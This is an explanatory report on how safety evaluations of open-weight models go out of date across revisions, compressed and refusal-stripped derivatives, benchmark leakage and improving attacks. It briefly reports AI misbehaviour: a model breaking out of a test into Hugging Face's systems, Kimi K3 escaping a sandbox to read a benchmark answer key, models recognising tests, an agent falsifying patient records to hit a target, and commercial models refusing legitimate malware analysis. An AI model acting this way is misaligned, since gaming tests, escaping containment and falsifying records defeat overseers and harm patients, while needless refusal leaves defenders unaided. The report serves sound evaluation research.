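# Keeping safety evaluations and alignment current across open-weight model releases

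## Open-weight models, their versions and their safeguards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples are the language models Qwen (from Alibaba), Llama (from Meta) and those from DeepSeek. Most developers publish them on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Developers and outside researchers test these models for safety, but each test covers only one set of weights. New sets appear every few weeks and users modify the old ones, so a test result may be accurate but apply to a model that few people still run.

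### What a download contains

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to text. The weights determine how the model responds to its input, and the developer sets them through long and expensive training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the most important component for governance, because whoever holds them can repurpose the model without paying for that training again.

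Developers usually keep the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open source", which in software means that others can inspect and rebuild the whole product. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases. None came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Outside evaluators therefore have the finished model but little record of the data and code used to train it.

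The files are large but not unmanageable. A model that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published in August 2026 has 1.7 trillion parameters and takes up 893 gigabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. That is a little over four bits per parameter, and the whole model fits on an ordinary external drive. (Running it is another matter, and takes a server full of specialised chips. Many smaller models run on a laptop.)

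A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. It can delete its own page, but copies remain on other people's disks, and their holders can pass them on indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Licences offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited using for military purposes. If a tester finds a serious flaw a month after release, the developer can publish better weights but cannot make anyone switch to them.

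### Versions, revisions and derivatives

A *version* is a release in a developer's series, such as GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A *revision* is a new set of weights that the developer issues under an existing version name. A *derivative* is a model that somebody makes by altering released weights, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of data), merging them with another model's weights or compressing them.

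Revisions cause the most confusion, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In April 2026 DeepSeek published a preview of V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, and its weights are called 0424 after their date. In August the company issued another set, 0813. Willison first saw 0813 as a hosted service with no obvious announcement page, and the weights followed. The chipmaker NVIDIA's model card (a page that describes a model and its intended uses), *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, presents 0813 as the official release that supersedes the preview. It also lists a new component for speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a model by drafting several words ahead and then checking them. DeepSeek claims that 0813 has "greatly enhanced agentic capabilities", meaning that it is better at carrying out long tasks with software tools. Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reproduces DeepSeek's description.

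Such an improvement matters at least as much to a safety tester as to a customer. Yet both sets of weights are called V4 Pro. If an evaluator publishes a result for "DeepSeek V4 Pro" without a date, readers cannot tell which model it describes. Only testing both can show whether they are equally safe. The name is also a poor guide to how much has changed, since the developer alone decides whether a new set of weights gets a new number.

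A revised model does not replace its predecessor the way a software update does. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people adopt open language models, lists original and revised weights separately. By late May 2026, DeepSeek's R1 had 24.8 million downloads and its revision, R1-0528, had 8.8 million. DeepSeek's V3 had 16.5 million and its revision, V3-0324, had 5.2 million. These are lifetime totals and the originals had a few months' head start, so they do not show which version people run now. But they suggest that many people who downloaded the original never downloaded the revision.

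Derivatives of open-weight models appear quickly. NVIDIA (2026) released a compressed copy of V4 Pro 0813 on 27 August, about two weeks after the original. The compression method, quantization, saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. This changes the weights slightly and may also change the model's behaviour. Sometimes the copy is more popular than the original. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, then eleven days old, and 1.38 million for a research group's compressed copy. Another copy, labelled as having its refusals removed, had 27,100 downloads. An "uncensored" derivative of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had 1.73 million, compared with 7.52 million for the original.

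### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The technical report *DeepSeek V4* says that series was pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue a text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or decline them. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that people or automatic graders judge to be good. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended.

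The effects of safety training are stored in the model's weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Safety training is therefore a *model-level safeguard*, meaning one that is included when someone downloads the weights. Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it, is another. A *system-level safeguard*, or guardrail, is protection that a company builds around a model it hosts, and it is not included with the weights. One filter might check each request before the model receives it, and another might check each answer before the user sees it. The company can also watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts.

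The two levels differ in what the developer can do after release. Hall explains in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026) that a company that keeps its model to itself can restrict how people use it and adjust the safeguards when new risks come up. Whoever runs a downloaded model makes those decisions instead. A business that hosts an open model for its customers may add its own filters, but a private user may add none. Users can also attack the model-level safeguards, either by phrasing requests to get around them (jailbreaking) or by fine-tuning the model. Özcan and colleagues describe such fine-tuning as cheap, and add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

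Some developers also publish base models, which have gone through pretraining only. In April, DeepSeek published "Base" weights for both V4 models alongside the finished versions. Anyone who starts from a base model has no safety training to remove.

A developer's control over a model can also hinder legitimate security work. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it works in an isolated computing environment. If Ghosh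 is right, testing the weights alone misses part of the risk for any model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot test that part in advance, because it does not know what system each user will build.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, including dangerous things. In the autumn of 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran one on GLM-5.3, giving it security fixes for the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of cyber capabilities, at about the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

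A *propensity evaluation* measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a tester might ask a model to repair a program, leave it able to edit the checks that decide whether the repair has worked, and count how often it edits the checks instead of fixing the fault. The model is able to do either, so the test measures its tendency rather than its ability.

A *safeguard evaluation* measures how well a model's protections resist attempts to misuse it. The tester sends harmful requests, some disguised or reworded, and records the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get the harmful answer. Özcan and colleagues cite adversarial tests of DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that techniques for getting around safeguards develop about as fast as the safeguards do. The results of a safeguard evaluation can therefore become outdated even if the model's weights don't change.

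A model that refuses every request for help with an attack does well on a safeguard evaluation, but it may still be able to carry one out. Tests of a hosted model may measure the company's filters as well as the weights, in which case the score does not apply to the downloaded model.

### How often developers release, and how far the copies spread

Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* reports that strong new open models were already arriving weekly in 2025. According to its spring report, Hugging Face (2026), the Chinese company Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- to ninefold. These figures count repositories, which are separately published sets of files, and one version can be spread across many repositories. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 family alone.

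Distinct releases are less frequent but still come quickly. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a log compiled from Hugging Face's data, lists fifteen notable releases in the 29 days to 14 July 2026, including some speech and image models. DeepSeek published its two V4 models in April, revisions of V4 Flash in July and V4 Pro in August, and V4.1 Flash in October. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February and Qwen3.8-27B in August, and by early December Qwen's *Collections* page showed Qwen4 weights being uploaded. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of 817 open-weight models from 270 organisations, dates GLM-5.3 to 4 September.

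Qwen is the most downloaded family by a wide margin. Lambert and Brand put it at 942 million cumulative downloads by March 2026, with Llama second at 476 million. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives Hugging Face's figure of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for 2026 up to August, and *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion in six months. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads over the five years to August 2025 for all 851,000 models it studied. Growth has been large, but it can only be measured roughly because the counting methods differ.

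Downloads are a crude measure of how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, so an automated process that fetches a small model every night adds to the total each time, while a company that fetches a model once and serves a million customers adds only one download. They don't count downloads from other sites. DeepSeek had only 128 million downloads by January 2026, but in June 2025 its V3 and R1 models produced up to 75.6% of the open-model text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. A tester who chose models by downloads alone would give DeepSeek's too low a priority.

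Derivative counts are mostly reported by model family, and they vary by source. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. By the end of November the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. Alibaba's own figure, reported by Rai, was already above 300,000 in August. Alibaba also says it has released more than 460 open models. Dividing Hugging Face's August count by 460 gives an average of about 330 derivatives per model, though a popular model presumably has far more. Lambert and Brand find derivatives through a tag naming the parent model, so they miss copies without it.

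Few people use most of these copies. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, states that 85.6% of the site's models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads. An evaluator can safely ignore the rarely downloaded models if the aim is to cover what people use, though not if the worry is a single malicious user. The site held 2.96 million public models at the time, so even 1.5% of them is some 44,000 models.

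Nobody will run a full set of safety tests on 44,000 models, let alone repeat it for each revision. People instead rely on results from a few well-studied releases and assume that they hold for the rest. How far that assumption is justified depends on how well test results for one release predict those for the next release, or for a copy that someone else has modified.

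## What a safety evaluation shows and when it goes out of date

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web pages' code. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. These figures, from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), depend not only on K3 but also on how the two bodies ran the model, what they asked of it and what else existed that summer.

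### The five parts of a result

An evaluation result is a claim about five things. The first is the *weights*, in this case those of K3 in mid-July. The *configuration* is everything else that shapes the model's answers, such as the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message), the tools the model can use, the numerical precision of the weights and any filters. The *test set* is the tasks and the scoring method. The *assumed attacker* is the person the tester imitates. In the network test, this person already had a way into the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The *surrounding world* includes the defences an attacker would meet and the other models available. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institutes placed K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models.

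The *currency* of a result is how closely those five things still match today's model, setting and threats. It differs from validity, which is whether the test measured the right thing. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that have a memory, describes a test in which one of the agent's tools returned the message "Task complete". The model then stopped before sending out any stolen data, so it appeared safe. That result was invalid from the start rather than out of date. Currency also differs from reproducibility, which is whether repeating the test on the same model gives the same result. A valid, reproducible result may still be out of date because everyone has stopped using the model that was tested.

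### Changed weights and changed settings

A result goes out of date most simply when the weights change but the model's name stays the same. DeepSeek's hosted service has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months. A customer using deepseek-chat at the end of that period could learn very little about it from a test run at the beginning.

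Small version changes can matter too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then lost most of that gain at the next point release.

Some developers decide in advance how long a result will last. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes an approach in which, if a model stays below an "alert threshold", the company assumes that anything it develops before the next scheduled test will also stay below the dangerous level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company is working to add some of the abilities that could break this assumption, because they make the product more useful. The paper calls for developers to justify how long a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) remains valid.

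Test settings can change even when the tester doesn't change them. Many open-weight models come with a chat template, a short program that formats a conversation for the model, and many templates insert today's date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, ran six models on four benchmarks and varied only the date. Moving it by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. They also reran 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B under eight other dates between 2024 and 2026. Depending on the date, 15% to 32% of the prompts failed. A tester who repeated the jailbreak test on another day could easily have recorded an improvement in safety that was caused by the change of date.

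The effect on overall rates is smaller than this suggests. All 786 prompts had succeeded under the original date, so a new date could only turn successes into failures. When Zahran and colleagues used harmless requests that they had not selected in this way, no date in the same range significantly changed how often the models refused. Changing the date can flip individual outcomes near the borderline, and a stored collection of successful attacks contains many of these. Zahran and colleagues also checked eleven evaluation packages and found that none fixes the date by default.

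Changing the numerical precision is a larger change. It can be a change to the configuration or to the published weights, since a host may round the weights when loading a model, or someone may publish the rounded copy as a derivative. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score went up, so checking text quality alone would have missed the drop in refusals.

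Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit compression reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with a set of jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%, but made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply once one had begun. Kadadekar tested two other 4-bit copies of the same Llama model and found that they refused 21 to 23 percentage points *less* often than the original. The studies used different prompts and compression methods, so their results do not contradict each other, but together they rule out any standard correction for compression. Both found little change in refusals with one popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies in that format. The largest models in these studies have about seven billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. For now, evaluators have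 to test each compressed copy to know whether it is safe.

### Tests that stop working

A test stops being useful when the best models approach the maximum score. In the K3 assessment, the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated network, and the two most reliable completed all 32 in six and seven of ten attempts. This leaves little room to measure how much better the next model is. K3 and GLM-5.2 reached steps 17 and 11, still far enough from the end for the test to separate them.

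Test questions can also leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four open base models by giving each a few solved problems and a new one, then letting it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the test's next problems in order, with their solutions and even a typo from the original. By this method, 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, had leaked into ERNIE, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Counting every leaked problem as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. This correction is harsh because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised, but the original ranking was clearly unreliable.

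Finished models show signs of the same problem. The paper cites an audit in which Kimi K3.1's output included rules from a benchmark's hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, though nobody had given it those rules. The output of its predecessor, K3, never did. A repeat of the experiment found such rules in the output on 14.3% of tasks for K3.1 and 1.6% for K3. The benchmark was compromised for K3.1, though it had worked reasonably well for K3.

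All of these are capability tests, where a leak makes a model look more able, and so more dangerous, than it is, whereas a leaked safety test makes it look too safe. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that safety datasets may end up in developers' alignment training data, so that the model learns to refuse those particular requests. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) says that deleting the exact questions from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases, discussions of the answers and synthetic examples may remain.

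Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most for propensity evaluations, because a model that behaves well only when observed will pass them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It said so in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching a model's output for remarks about being tested therefore misses most cases.

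Anthropic has since looked for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity connected the belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Because Anthropic hardly estimates how this belief affects behaviour, cheema argues, readers cannot tell how far to discount the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. It also cites earlier work which found that open-weight models can recognise tests and that this ability grows with model size. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing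 in Kimi-K3* found that K3's reasoning on biology tasks was full of references to a "grader", including on tasks that had none. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model's internal activity themselves, which they generally cannot do for Mythos.

Leaks and evaluation awareness make a test go out of date, but they don't necessarily make its old results out of date. A model that finished training in March cannot have memorised a test that leaked in June, so its March score stands, but the same test may give a misleading score for the next version.

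A model that can search the web is an exception, because it can use answers that appeared long after its training ended. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (August 2026) reported that K3 had got out of a security firm's test environment, downloaded the benchmark's answer key from GitHub and read the solution.

### Better attackers and a changed world

The result of a safeguard evaluation is easiest to interpret as the amount of effort needed to get around the safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That is a large improvement, but it measures the working hours of experts using the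 tools of 2025. In *A Red-Team Study*, an attacker model working for days without a human expert found failures in every category of harm. The two studies tested different things, so their times are not comparable. But if software can do the expert's work, safeguards that take several hours to get around are a much smaller obstacle.

A fixed collection of attacks will miss this kind of progress, and it may also miss a new model's weaknesses. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that only 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks succeeded when reused from one generation of Google's Gemma models on another. A low success rate with old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new model is safe.

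Capability results also depend on elicitation, the work evaluators do to draw out what a model can do, through better instructions, better tools or a larger budget. K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts within 100 million tokens. The same weights might succeed more often with more tokens or better software around them, so the published figure is best treated as a minimum.

The world around a model can change while the model stays the same, as happened with GLM-5.2. In the K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI describe it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. Within weeks K3 had overtaken it, scoring 32% on ExploitBench against GLM-5.2's 24%. By the autumn, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first.

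Defenders' plans also depend on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If the lag is eight months, defenders have about eight months to prepare for whatever a closed model can do now. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, but in later tests DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. The institute does not claim that open models will catch up as quickly with the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities, but it did conclude that defenders "have a short window to prepare" (quoted in Import AI, 2026). Security plans from 2025 that assumed the longer lag need revising.

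### Results that repeat exactly and still go out of date

Downloaded weights are a hard case for this definition of currency because they never change. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that scientists should prefer open-weight models partly for this reason. One study found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that half of the comparison. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it again years later.

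With some care, researchers can reproduce a model's output exactly. Zahran and colleagues reproduced all 786 successful jailbreaks byte for byte when they kept the date and the rest of the setup fixed. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models and got identical text every time. But small technical differences can change the results. Zahran and colleagues found that changing only the batch size (how many prompts the computer processes together) switched 4.2% of answers between right and wrong. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record their hardware and software, and when and where they downloaded the model.

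If a tester reruns a June 2026 safeguard evaluation of GLM-5.2 in December under identical conditions, the score will be the same. It will still show how well GLM-5.2 resists the attacks used in June, but by then users need to know how well it resists December's attacks. A downloaded copy's weights stay fixed while attackers improve, so its actual resistance to misuse can only decline unless its user adds protection.

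People usually consult a safety evaluation to decide whether to run a model now, and even a carefully worded result can become a poor basis for that decision while remaining true. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model "at the time of its release" in November 2025. Later releases cannot make that finding false, but they can make it wrong to infer that the model is still the most capable. Including a date in the claim at least helps readers see that they need to check that inference.

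### Tying a result to the exact model

To check whether a result still applies, you first need to know which model it describes. Abraham and Bucknall investigated whether the public can find this out for hosted models. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and, on a shorter list of questions, seven hosting services. The 29 questions for the nine companies covered topics such as stable version names, records of changes, the retirement of old models and links between safety tests and the versions in service. The nine companies earned an average of 16.4 out of 37 points.

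| What the company makes public | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way for customers to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| The exact version that it evaluated | 1, in part |
| A way to trace the model in service back to its evaluation | 0 |

Links between test results and specific model versions are scarcer than the tests themselves. OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI does not specify which of these it tested. Anthropic earned the partial credit in the table because it names the exact version it evaluated, but some of its figures are the highest scores from several internal versions.

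One person scored the companies, and a second checked the evidence without rescoring them, so individual scores are open to dispute. The zero in the last row is more reliable because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. It covers only public information, and a company may well keep better records internally.

The study leaves out open-weight models that have no hosted service, but it covers DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish weights and also serve their models. Both scored zero on all seven questions about linking safety evaluations to versions. Of the seven hosting services, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it serves each model. Compression can affect refusals, so users of the other six cannot assume that a test of the original weights applies to the model they are served.

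For a model that people can download, a cryptographic hash could link the evaluation results to the weights that were tested. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single bit produces a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A tester would publish the hashes of the weight files with the results. Anyone who later downloaded the model could hash their own copy and compare, and a match would mean the weights are identical.

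A hash would have helped with the K3 assessment. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July and mention that K3's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July. A tester who can use a model only through a hosted service has no file to hash, so Moonshot would have had to publish the hash of the weights it was serving. People who later downloaded K3 could then have checked their files against it.

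Hosts can use hashes too. Replicate identifies each model it serves by a hash of its contents and keeps older ones available, which Abraham and Bucknall take as proof that the idea works in a commercial service. Customers still have to trust the host, because without the model's files they cannot recompute the hash or confirm that the host used those files to answer a request.

A genuine hash match proves that the files are the same, but not that the test was good or that the tester ran it on those files. It also doesn't record the system prompt, date, tools or filters used in the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends that researchers publish "versioned evaluation manifests", which could list these settings beside the hashes.

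A hash mismatch is even less informative, because a compressed copy, a copy with its refusals removed and a copy with one harmless bit changed would all fail to match, and the hash doesn't show which is dangerous. Many people run derivatives, so they will often learn from a hash only that nobody has tested their model.

### Which research findings last longest

Alignment researchers also study open-weight models to reach general findings, some of which go out of date faster than others as new models are released. How quickly this happens depends largely on whether the finding is about an effect's existence, its cause, its size, or which method works best.

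Findings that an effect exists should stay valid longest. Kadadekar showed that a compressed model can keep its quality but lose many of its refusals. One sound demonstration establishes that this can happen, whatever later models do. Michaelov and colleagues accept such evidence even from closed models that nobody can run again. The finding may still matter less in practice if the effect stops appearing in newer models.

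Explanations stay valid longer than measurements, provided that new models still work in the same way. Kaya tested whether compression changes refusals because of the particular rounding errors it introduces, or whether any disturbance of that size would do the same. Random changes of equal size had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the actual rounding errors reversed the effect, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion. The particular pattern of errors was therefore responsible in the two models where Kaya had found a shift. This explanation could well hold for the models of 2027, but it does not show in advance which compressed copies will be dangerous. Kadadekar tried to identify them with four kinds of internal measurement, and none separated the dangerous copies from the rest.

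The measured size of an effect goes out of date quickly. Kaya found a 10.3-point fall in compliance for one compressed copy of one model on one set of prompts. Copies of the same model in other formats gave different figures, and there is no reason to expect a new version of the model to give the same figure.

Findings about which method is best probably go out of date fastest. They depend on the sizes of at least two effects, either of which can change, and the gap between two good methods is often smaller than the effects. In Kaya's experiments, the compression method AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen's behaviour but not the one in Llama's, so even two models from the same period would lead to different advice. Rankings of defences also go out of date because attackers concentrate on whichever defence becomes popular. A ranking can still hold after the measured results change if one method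 is far ahead or if all the results move together.

This ordering rests more on reasoning than on data. Checking it properly would require retesting a large sample of old findings on new models. Until then, a reader of a 2023 paper on fine-tuning can reasonably expect the effect it describes to occur in current models, but needs new measurements to know how large it is and which defence works best.

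## Whether a new version is as safe as the one before

A new version of an open-weight model can be less safe than the one it replaces, even though newer models do better on safety tests on average. Many users will assume that the new version is at least as safe, with some reason, because developers can see how people misuse their models and fix what they find, and safety training methods improve. But when DeepSeek issues new weights for V4 Pro, or Z.ai follows GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, users often have to decide whether to switch before anyone outside the company has tested the new model.

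### Newer models are safer on average

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for the presumption. The study put 72 models, 46 of them open-weight, in control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. A separate model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

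Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was -0.612 across all the models and -0.463 among the open-weight ones, where -1 would mean that each model violated less than every older one and 0 would mean no relationship. Newer models are often larger, and larger models did better, but among open-weight models the effect of date remained after Nakao and Takemoto accounted for size. They also rewrote each instruction as a harmless one and found no significant correlation between how often a model refused these and its violation rate, so the safer models were not simply refusing everything.

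If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of -0.463 means that the newer of two randomly chosen open-weight models is the safer one about two times in three. Many such pairs come from different companies or were released more than a year apart. Successive versions are often only months apart, so the odds that the newer one is safer are probably closer to even. Nakao and Takemoto found that the trend was weaker or uneven within the Qwen and Gemini families. They tested only undisguised instructions, so the trend may not hold for disguised ones. Despite the trend, the median open-weight model committed violations in 72.8% of its responses.

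*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a large safety improvement from one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to a later version, Qwen3.8-27B. Coding agents were given 212 software tasks that each contain a trap, such as a package that secretly sends out passwords once the agent installs it, and a program checked whether the harm occurred. The newer model avoided the harm in 310 matched cases where the older one had caused it, while the reverse happened in only 5.

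Several of the paper's authors work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The way they built the tasks may also have favoured the newer model. They revised each task to try to make Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the older generation, fall into the trap. These tasks probably suit the weaknesses of Qwen3.5-27B as well, so a successor with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would look better. This effect is still unlikely to explain a ratio of 62 to 1.

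### Single steps in the wrong direction

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* used an automated search to evolve attacks against four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The attacks produced harmful answers 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Someone who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 assuming that newer models are safer would have chosen the most vulnerable of the four generations.

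The search is partly random, so the paper repeated it three times per model with different random seeds. All three results for Gemma 3 were higher than all three for Gemma 2, but this is weak evidence. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and 2 of those separate the groups completely, so chance alone would produce a complete split 1 time in 10. An earlier edition of the paper reported p-values near 0.03 because of a software error. Four runs per model would reduce the probability of a complete split by chance to 1 in 35, and the paper recommends at least five.

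A simpler check in the same paper gives firmer evidence. Given 400 standard harmful prompts, without any search, Gemma 2 gave harmful answers 5.2% of the time and Gemma 3 did so 11.3% of the time. The difference of about 6 points has a 95% margin of error of just under 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reliability of the model that judged the answers is a bigger worry. It was small, and a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful labels it rechecked. The cause of the rise is also unknown. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, which may have disrupted its safety training, but it was also larger than Gemma 2 and its training data may have differed in other ways.

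*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, which measures how often an agent breaks rules when under pressure to meet a target, rather than how well it resists attack. The paper's current edition covers models from 2026. In one scenario, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax M2.7, an open-weight model, overwrote the records of 25 others so that they passed the screening. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each in two wordings, and a panel of four models judges the results.

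Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors. The violation rate fell in five successors and rose in four, about the split expected by chance. Only two of the nine changes were large enough to rule out chance. Both were increases in closed models, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20 and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. None of the changes in the four open-weight pairs was large enough to rule out chance.

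| Open-weight pair | Violations, old | Violations, new | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 0905 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | -11.2 to +15.0 |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | -11.8 to +21.2 |
| GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | -5.4 | -20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | -6.6 | -15.0 to +1.8 |

Every interval in the table includes zero, so the rates alone do not establish that any of these models became safer or less safe. The severity of the violations gives a little more information. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average fell from 1.96 to 0.92 between the two GLM versions and from 1.68 to 1.37 between the two MiniMax versions, and neither fall is likely to be due to chance. The comparison leaves out DeepSeek because of the researchers' institutional policy. The scenarios are synthetic, and Li and colleagues present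 them as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often agents misbehave in real use.

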